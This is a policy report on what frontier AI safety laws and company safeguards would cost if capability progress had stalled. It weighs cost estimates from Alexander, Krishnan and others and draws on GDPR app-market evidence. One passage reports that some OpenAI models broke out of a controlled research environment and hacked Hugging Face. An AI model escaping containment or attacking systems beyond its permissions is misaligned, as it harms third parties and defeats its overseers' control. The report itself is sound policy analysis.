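# What frontier AI safeguards would cost if AI progress had truly stalled

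## What the safeguards are and what a real stall would change

Frontier AI safeguards are the laws, tests, company policies, filters and release limits meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The field uses "catastrophic" fairly narrowly. Under California's law, it covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

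Nearly all of these safeguards date from 2023 or later, and much of the case for them is that models improve quickly, so the rules should exist before the dangerous models do. This report asks what the safeguards would have cost if that improvement had stopped. The question is counterfactual, since capability is rising fast as of December 2026. But a precaution has costs even when the feared harm never comes, and nobody can judge it fairly without knowing them. Developers would have borne some of these costs, and users, regulators and perhaps the people who gave the warnings would have borne the rest.

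### The safeguards in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law in force. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the risks they have found in their internal use of their models. Frontier developers of any size must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. The law also bars retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns.

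The law's cost depends as much on what it omits as on what it requires. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. An earlier bill, SB 1047, went much further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 dropped, including a required way to shut a model down, duties that applied before training began, and yearly outside audits.

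The European Union's AI Act reaches further. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced ones, have extra duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. They must also meet cybersecurity requirements. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories adopt a safety framework and submit a report on each model before it reaches the market.

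The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The change may have felt smaller than it sounds because the European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and expected them to continue much as before. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, notes that a proposed delay to other parts of the Act does not directly affect these powers.

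Two more states have passed laws that are not yet in effect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes most of its language from California's law. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it differs by setting a shorter deadline for incident reports, requiring a filing every two years that names the company's main owners, and creating an office with power to write further rules. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, which no American state had required before. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must see unredacted material and that the company must publish a redacted version of the findings. Connecticut has also passed whistleblower rules modeled on California's, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

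The table shows how the four main laws differ. Its details come from National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), Steptoe, Wiley Rein, Wilson Sonsini, and the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | $1 million per violation |
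| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | As in California | As in New York | Yearly independent audit | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code | Outside evaluators with exceptions, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

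Governments also test models, mostly by agreement with developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for early government access. Ten days later the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, so cooperation is not entirely voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models in cooperation with their developers.

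Companies also have their own policies, some older than any of the laws. Twenty companies have promised to publish safety frameworks by signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The best-known frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, share a basic design. The company names a worrying capability in advance, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a pathogen, and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the company applies stronger measures, which may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), filters that block dangerous requests, or release to only a few chosen customers.

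Congress has passed no federal equivalent. The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the original version. Large developers would face yearly audits, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their risk controls continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend for up to 90 days a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would need to make a new finding to renew the order.

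The bill would also have barred states from adding their own duties in the same areas, which lawyers call preemption. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The House has not moved quickly on AI generally, either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

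### Compute thresholds

Most of these laws apply based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is a total number of these operations over a model's entire training. People often confuse this total with FLOPS, the number of operations a chip performs per second, because the abbreviations look alike.

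For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ operations, which is the California threshold. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to do this, and ten thousand would take about four months. California's count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work from the first training run to those stages.

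Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer plans it before training begins, when nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. In the EU, for example, a provider that expects to cross 10²⁵ operations in training may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

Computation is only a proxy for danger, so the EU allows for errors in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The American state laws have no such adjustment, though California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

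The tenfold gap between the two thresholds affects who bears the cost. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, and the true numbers are probably higher because developers seldom publish their training compute. Either way, the laws apply to a small group of rich companies. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because more efficient training can produce equally capable models with less compute than the threshold.

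### Four meanings of "stall"

People who say that AI has stalled may mean any of the following:

1. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, yields smaller gains for each increase in scale.
2. The best models stop gaining capability.
3. The cost of a given capability stops falling.
4. Businesses and the public are slow to take AI up, whatever it can do.

These can easily happen separately. Pretraining could yield smaller gains than expected while the best models kept improving, because developers have other ways to improve a model, such as reinforcement learning or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Models can also be very dangerous even if adoption is slow, because an attacker needs only one model and can use it whether or not businesses have adopted it.

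The cost of safeguards depends on the capability of the best models, so a true stall means that the best models stop gaining capability for many years. Prices could keep falling during a stall, and adoption could continue without slowing. A pause that later ends is a different case, because what developers and regulators had built for stronger models would become useful once progress resumed.

Both of the well-known stall claims of recent years described something weaker than a true stall. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. His claim was about pretraining, and by then OpenAI had already previewed a model that used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its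 rivals soon followed.

The second wave came in August 2025 with the release of GPT-5. After more than two years of rising expectations, many users and commentators found the model a smaller step than its name implied, and some concluded that progress was running out. But part of the annoyance was about the model's manner and the sudden removal of an older model that people liked, which OpenAI then restored. Disappointment that a product fell short of its publicity is poor evidence about the limits of the technology.

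In hindsight, neither claim of a stall looks right. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. According to CSIS, this led the White House to briefly consider a government review before release. The administration had campaigned against AI regulation, so it had no motive to exaggerate the advance. Capability has kept rising quickly since then.

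### What would stay useful

If Mythos had been the last advance, its ability to find vulnerabilities would still have become cheaper. Chips improve, training methods get more efficient, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. CSIS repeats the reported training cost of $6 million, but adds that the full cost of the computing behind the model seems to have been much higher. Even at the higher cost, R1 showed how fast a follower can approach the leaders on a smaller budget.

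So a true stall could make some dangers worse for a while. An ability that a few companies now keep behind filters could, some years later, be available in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs such a model can usually remove its filters. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The present law might well not cover them, since a model that copies the ability with less compute can fall below the law's compute threshold.

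In a true stall, filters against requests that current models could dangerously fulfil would still serve their purpose, as would security around existing weights (which also delays the spread of copies), incident reports and whistleblower protection. Preparation for models that never came would be wasted: tests for abilities that no model acquires, plans for capability levels that no model reaches, and officials on standby for emergencies that only a stronger system could cause. Many safeguards mix the two. A safety framework, for example, covers what a model can do today and what its successor might do, often in the same paragraph, so only part of the effort would be wasted.

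This sorting assumes that existing models can already contribute to serious harm. Mythos makes that hard to deny for cyberattacks. Someone who thinks current models add little to what an attacker could find in a library will count more of the biological safeguards as wasted. The laws partly accommodate that view by excluding information that is otherwise publicly available in much the same form.

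### The evidence dilemma and the counting rule

Policymakers cannot know in advance whether a stall is coming. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in its first full edition of January 2025. If governments act early, on thin evidence, the measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come only when the harm does, too late for the measures to work.

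If AI progress truly stalled, acting early would prove at least partly unnecessary. Adding up the costs would show how expensive that mistake was, but not whether the precaution was wise, which also depends on how likely a stall was and how bad it would have been to act too late if progress had continued. A stall would also be hard to recognise at first. After one flat year, a careful regulator would have little reason to dismantle any safeguards, since the doubters of 2024 and 2025 had wrongly thought that progress was ending. Some spending would therefore be reasonable at the time even if it later proved wasteful.

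A safeguard's cost includes only spending that would not have happened without it, which excludes a good deal. AGORA's text of SB 53 includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS similarly finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and that those that became law mirror what industry was already doing. So if a company already had a framework, most of its spending on that framework is not a cost of SB 53. Paying a lawyer to check the framework against the statute is a cost, and so is any reporting the company would otherwise have skipped. The Illinois audit is new spending for any developer that would not have commissioned one anyway. Security spending has to be split between safeguards and ordinary business, because a company would guard its weights against competitors even if nobody worried about catastrophe.

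A team that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can also report it to Illinois, so its salaries count only once toward the cost of complying with the two states' overlapping laws.

The baseline, meaning what companies would have done anyway, is uncertain because voluntary practice varies a lot between them. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The same legal duty could therefore cost one company very little and require another to fund a whole new department. Some firms may also have adopted policies to shape the laws or head them off, in which case the baseline already includes some of the law's influence. Voluntary measures still count towards the total cost of safeguards, so that total includes a filter that a company installs against catastrophic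 misuse even though no law requires it.

A true stall would change how much developers would spend on safeguards without a law. After several years without a stronger model, a company under commercial pressure might want to shrink its testing team and stop updating its framework. A law that prevented this would then require spending that the company now chooses to make. The same law could cost a developer almost nothing in 2026 and a noticeable sum ten years into a stall.

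## The view that the safeguards are cheap insurance

Some people think that if AI progress had truly stalled, the safeguards would be a small waste at worst. The laws in force mostly require a few large companies to write down, test and report what they do about catastrophic risk, and the added cost would be tiny compared with what these companies already spend. They compare the safeguards to home insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house never burns down.

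Scott Alexander gave cost figures for this view in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the danger from AI very seriously, so he is not a neutral source. He wrote about competition with China and did not discuss a stall, but his figures apply to both questions.

### Alexander's estimate

He first notes that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball all focus on the same few duties for the largest developers, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help make a biological weapon. To price the testing, he starts with two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, that already run similar tests on publicly available models. He guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Big companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits,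 so he rounds the total up to $25 million for a developer repeating the work itself.

He compares this with the cost of training a next-generation model, which he puts at $25 billion to $75 billion, also a guess. Testing adds 0.1% to the cost of training at the lower figure and about 0.03% at the higher one.

Salaries and computing time for testers are only part of the cost. Some people who work in AI labs told Alexander that most of it would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. This is the only input from people with direct knowledge, but he does not name them or say how many he asked, and it sounds more like an impression than an accounting figure. It is also a lot of money, since 1% of the training costs he uses is $250 million to $750 million.

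He allows another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were independent audits and a way for governments to verify where advanced chips are, though he admits he doesn't know the details. Illinois has since required the audits by law. For a company that spends tens of billions of dollars, 1% seems ample for auditors' fees and the staff time involved. The cost of the chip checks is harder to judge because it depends on whether existing chips can report their location or need new hardware, and some of it would fall on chipmakers and data centers. His total leaves out a complete halt to AI development, since most people who want one want China to be bound by it too.

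Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and estimates that this advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If safeguards make American training runs 2% more expensive, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best (10 ÷ 1.02) instead of 10 times. If computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, that drop shortens the lead by three to six days. This calculation assumes that computing power is the right thing to measure in a race with China.

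### What to compare the cost with

The $25 billion to $75 billion figure for a model's cost is the least reliable number in the argument. Epoch AI, which tracks developers' spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for all its research and training in 2024, including failed experiments, and cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. At that rate, no single model can have cost $25 billion. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart that uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $500 million, $25 million of testing adds 5% to the cost, fifty times the share that Alexander gives.

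The $25 million pays for a year of testing, so it is better compared with a developer's yearly spending than with a single run. In a year, a large developer tests several models, runs many experiments and serves its customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, $25 million is about 0.06% of the yearly bill. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. They included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which is eighty times Alexander's testing budget. His estimate of a thousandth is therefore about right, if a little high, although his reasoning for it was wrong.

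These companies spend so much partly because they expect better models. In a true stall they would presumably train less, and a fixed testing budget would take a larger share of their remaining spending. If a developer of Anthropic's size cut its yearly spending by 90%, to about $7 billion, $25 million would still be under 0.4% of the total. The lab employees' tenfold figure, $250 million, would be nearly 4%, a noticeable expense. But much of that figure is the cost of delay, which would be lower with no better model waiting. Some duties would also lighten, because California requires transparency reports only when a developer releases a new model.

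All of this measures the cost as a share of a budget. Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that the larger cost is slower work throughout the company, which does not appear in a budget.

### Benefits that would survive a stall

Alexander also thinks the safeguards have benefits that have little to do with superhuman AI. These matter more in a stall than they did in his own argument, because if the feared models never arrive, the part of the spending meant to prepare for them produces only these side benefits.

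One safeguard is protection for model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. The weights would still be worth stealing in a stall, perhaps more than before, because the thief would get the best model anyone was going to make. But the law's benefit is only the security that companies would not have bought anyway, and requiring them to describe their precautions may not add much.

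Checks on where advanced chips are could help a government police a future treaty and also catch smugglers. Alexander notes that the American bureau responsible for stopping smuggling has about $50 million a year for the job, which experts consider too little. Chips would keep some strategic value if AI progress stalled, because people need them to run existing models as well as to train new ones.

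He also argues that small rules now may prevent much larger ones later, because governments overreact after a disaster. He fears that even a minor AI accident could do to the industry what the attacks of 11 September 2001 did to aviation. If safety rules halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training, he thinks they would probably be worth it, but he offers no evidence that disclosure rules would reduce the risk that much.

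The benefit of preventing accidents does not depend on further AI progress, because existing models can already cause them. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

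It is less clear that modest rules restrain a government that wants to act. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the American government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. The law did not prevent this, though it was the kind of blunt, sudden measure Alexander wants to avoid. The restriction was temporary, but according to Kahn it helped prompt Britain to review what losing access to the best American models would do to its economy and security. One case cannot settle the question, and a federal law might have given Washington a better option.

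The remaining benefit Alexander cites is that American caution might strengthen advocates of caution in China. Most of that benefit would disappear in a stall, because both countries would have less to be cautious about.

### The insurance comparison

Whether a premium is worth paying depends on the risk as well as the price. For the safeguards, the comparison is:

C < p × L

The safeguards are worth their cost when C is less than p × L, where C is their yearly cost minus any side benefits, p is the chance that the stall is false and capability will keep rising, and L is the loss the safeguards would avoid in an average year if capability does keep rising.

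Suppose that C is $1 billion for one large developer, which is 2% of the middle of Alexander's range for training costs. Someone who is 90% sure of the stall has a p of 0.1, and should want the safeguards if they would avoid more than $10 billion of losses a year. Someone who is 99% sure should want them only if they would avoid more than $100 billion. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the safeguards lower its yearly chance by one percentage point, L is $10 billion. That is the break-even point for the first person and a tenth of what the second would need. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates.

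By this formula, someone who holds this view can think a stall quite likely and still want to pay for the safeguards, as long as the possible loss is large enough. If progress had truly stalled, p would in hindsight be zero, and any spending beyond the value of the side benefits would be lost, like premiums after a year without a fire.

Fire insurers have long records of how often houses burn and what the damage costs. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so people disagree by factors of a hundred or more about their probability (p) and the loss they would cause (L). Adding up the cost of the safeguards gives C but not p or L.

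A more awkward problem is that C and L are not independent. The safeguards are cheap largely because they require so little. SB 53 sets no particular standard of safety, and the auditors in Illinois will check whether companies have complied with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains. Rules this light may not prevent much. A critic could accept all of Alexander's figures and still think L is close to zero, in which case even $25 million a year is too much. Stricter rules can raise L, but they will probably raise C as well, and Alexander's estimate would then no longer apply.

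### The developers who support the rules

Some of the companies that pay for safeguards have supported requiring them by law. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, it said that the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would spare startups and smaller companies. It also argued that, without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement rare, at a time when the trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against the bill.

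The Illinois audit bill required more of developers, yet a second one supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, and OpenAI said it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. Chamber of Progress and two other trade groups opposed the bill. They objected that certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

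Critics attribute the developers' support to self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company was using fear of AI to obtain rules that it could meet easily and its smaller rivals could not. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

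Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company in a post on X, saying it tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, where models would have to wait for approval. SB 53 has no such requirement, so his objection applies to laws that might follow it. Kahn, who reports the exchange, sides with Amodei. He grants that large restaurant chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

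The exemptions are a good answer for startups, but they do less for a company just above California's $500 million revenue line. Spending $25 million a year on testing would take about 5% of that company's revenue, compared with about 0.04% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate of sales. The smaller company could test less, since SB 53 does not specify how much testing is enough, but the burden would still be heavier for it than for the leaders.

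If Sacks is right about the motive, the largest developers must find the safeguards cheap, because a company can use a rule against its rivals only if it can bear the rule more easily than they can. That is most of what Alexander claims, but it gives no reason to think that the safeguards work. OpenAI has also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which experts told Fortune (2026) was markedly weak on companies' liability for a catastrophe. Developers may prefer rules that require little of them, in which case their support is decent evidence about C but almost none about L.

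## The view that the main costs are hidden

Some critics think the friction that safeguards create costs companies much more than compliance does, so that Scott Alexander's estimate of 1–2% of training costs misses most of the burden. A company can list what it pays its testers, auditors and compliance lawyers, but its accounts don't show what it lost when a product launched a month late because four teams had to approve it, or when nobody proposed a product because the legal questions seemed tedious.

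### Krishnan's argument

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. Alexander's calculation holds only if a company can keep safety testing separate from its other work, and Krishnan thinks no organization can. Testers need a nearly finished model, engineers wait for the results, and someone has to decide how to respond if the results are bad. Krishnan calls this "coordination friction" and thinks it slows the whole company.

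Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department. He puts it at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, or 2.5%, and says it strains the business by far more than that. The headcount is rough. When a reader doubted that any company had 2,000 lawyers, Krishnan replied on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, that he had "triangulated" the number from about 500 attorneys in 2018 and later growth, and that it probably included other staff. He doesn't measure the strain, which matters more to his argument than the headcount. He grants that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

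The privacy reviews at Meta, Facebook's parent, are better evidence. Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Executives complained that the reviews slowed product launches, and The Information reports that the company then gave product teams the final say over releases. Meta has also moved to automate the low-risk reviews, and internal documents showed it was considering the same for AI safety. The delays were therefore serious enough that a rich company reorganized to avoid them. But Meta's privacy teams had the authority to delay a launch, and SB 53 gives no official the power to delay a model's release.

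Alexander replied to Krishnan that the lab employees' tenfold figure already covered friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepts 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he sees friction as a structural limit on how fast a company can move rather than as a tax. That limit need not be proportional to anything the company spends.

Suppose a product needs ten decisions in a row, and each waits three working days for a lawyer who then spends an hour on it. The company pays for ten hours of legal work and launches six weeks late. If rivals are releasing stronger models every few months, those six weeks can decide which company has the best model. In a true stall, the delay would cost the company six weeks of sales from one product, which is bad but much less serious.

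Even so, a little friction would matter because the sums are so large. Anthropic's operating expenses are about $70 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If friction wasted 1% of that, it would cost $700 million a year, 28 times Alexander's testing budget. Nobody knows what percentage friction actually wastes.

### Recruitment and legal uncertainty

Krishnan thinks compliance also puts off the people AI companies most want to hire, whom he pictures as 22-year-old prodigies. One reader disagreed, having known many strong researchers who wanted to build AI with some care and ended up at Anthropic. The reader added that compliance work for the EU's AI Act is mostly applied research on testing models, which people are generally happy to do. Krishnan still doubted that most of them would want to do much of it. Both relied on personal impressions.

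Legal uncertainty is easier to pin down, because a company that isn't sure what a rule means may avoid things the rule allows. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the bill passed, gives several examples. It read the bill as placing no duties on a company that customizes someone else's model, but a reader pointed out that the bill's count of computing power included the original training run, so the bill might apply to such a company. A cautious startup would have to pay a lawyer to settle the point before treating itself as exempt.

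The author worried more about the whistleblower rules. An employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation and, on fairly thin evidence, get a court order freezing the dismissal for months. Regular briefings to the board on every whistleblower report would also create documents that plaintiffs could use in other lawsuits, so companies would concentrate on protecting themselves. The author, who admits to not being a labor lawyer, was making predictions about a bill and didn't estimate what these effects would cost.

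A stall would make the first problem worse. A company whose models had stopped improving would probably want to cut staff, and might start with the people who test for dangers that had not appeared. Those employees are also the most likely to have raised a safety concern.

### The branch closest to a stall

Krishnan does not oppose all safety rules. He thinks their value depends on at least five things: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to make it do what people intend, how many companies have the best models, how much regulation slows them, and how soon China catches up. Four settings for each give 1,024 possible worlds, which he had Anthropic's model Claude simulate. He warns that the result isn't accurate. He then draws a decision tree, which is more useful.

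Krishnan's argument starts with whether AI will improve itself in a runaway process, called recursive self-improvement. If it will and China is close behind, even a month's delay matters, and rules that slow American developers much would be a disaster. If it won't, capability rises gradually, and the effect of the rules depends on whether countries win by having the best models or the best products built on them. If the best models decide the outcome, the rules do almost no harm as long as America keeps its large lead in computing power. If it comes down to products, the harm depends on whether the rules slow those products down. The bad outcome Krishnan describes in that case is "Compliance morass and lawyerly obstruction everywhere."

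Krishnan's tree does not include a true stall, since models keep improving even on its gradual branch. But a stall would make products matter more, because companies would have to compete mainly on what they built with their models. Krishnan concludes that, without runaway self-improvement, more regulation makes sense only if it doesn't noticeably slow products and America keeps its computing advantage. In a stall, that advantage would no longer produce better models, so the main test would be whether regulation slows products.

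He cites Colorado's AI Act as evidence that rules on models slow products, but that law is about algorithmic discrimination and has little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 does better on his test, at least if *Out of Control* is right that a bank or hospital can customize a licensed model without taking on the developer's duties. Filters are the main exception, since they can block requests from any product that uses the filtered model.

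### Small firms

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and so has a stake in the question, argues that fixed duties most burden the companies least able to meet them. In the firm's paper on state AI laws, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) write that safety protocols, audits and disclosures may not be a significant burden for a company with hundreds of lawyers. A startup often has no general counsel and would have to build a compliance operation from nothing, which they think would change its culture and structure as well as its costs.

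In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes seven-person companies where most people have doctorates in computer science and no one has a background in law. He says, plausibly, that writing an impact report would slow them substantially.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, report that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state AI laws. They also cite nearly $16,000 a year in compliance costs for a small business in California and a possible loss of 92,000 jobs nationwide. But neither of these last two figures measures the cost of frontier safeguards. The $16,000 comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity rules, and the job losses come from applying Colorado's discrimination law to the whole country.

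Frontier laws exempt nearly all of these businesses. A coffee shop that uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53, and neither does a startup that trains a small model. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added a revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The threshold was $100 million at first and $500 million in the final law.

Appenzeller thinks compute thresholds are no protection because any fixed number is "a time bomb". By his figures, AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years. If that happened again, ten chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, which now takes ten thousand chips. This could happen even if AI progress stalled, since chips can improve without better models. Small companies would then cross California's compute threshold, though the revenue test would still exempt them from the heavier duties.

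He and his colleague Matt Perault prefer a revenue test, which California now has, but they note that one company reached a $500 million annual rate of sales in about 15 months with few employees. Such a company would have a little time to prepare, because the law uses the previous year's actual revenue, but would then face many of the same duties as Google. Out of Control adds that sharp thresholds can discourage firms from growing past them, as France's fifty-employee threshold does, and predicts that California will eventually narrow the exemption.

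The exemption did not satisfy the startup lobby. The American Innovators Network warned of fifty different state regimes in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). That worry is reasonable for future laws, but New York and Illinois have so far kept California's scope. Startups have more reason to object to the EU's AI Act, which has a lower compute threshold and compulsory filings. The law firm Mintz (2025) calls it the heavier burden for them.

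### What happened to apps under the GDPR

Economists have tried to measure the hidden costs of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

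The vanished apps had only about 3.3% of usage, so few people can have missed them. The apps that nobody launched mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The economists built a model of the market based on this finding and estimated that the law would cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run. The estimate falls to 17.5% if developers can partly predict success.

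They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. Critics of the safeguards have this kind of loss in mind, because an app that never launches doesn't show up as a compliance expense.

But the study has no control group. The economists compared developers in the EU with those in six distant countries, including India and Japan, and found that apps disappeared at similar rates in the year after the law took effect, 42.1% in the EU and between 37.7% and 50% in the other countries. They concluded that the GDPR had affected the whole world, but a cause unrelated to European law could also have produced these rates.

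A response from the University of Oxford (2022) proposes another explanation for the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store. Google was then removing outdated and low-quality apps on such a scale for the first time, and the total number of apps in Apple's store did not collapse in the same way. The disappearance is therefore poor evidence about the GDPR. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because Janßen and colleagues also found it in Apple's store, where the number of new apps had halved by late 2018.

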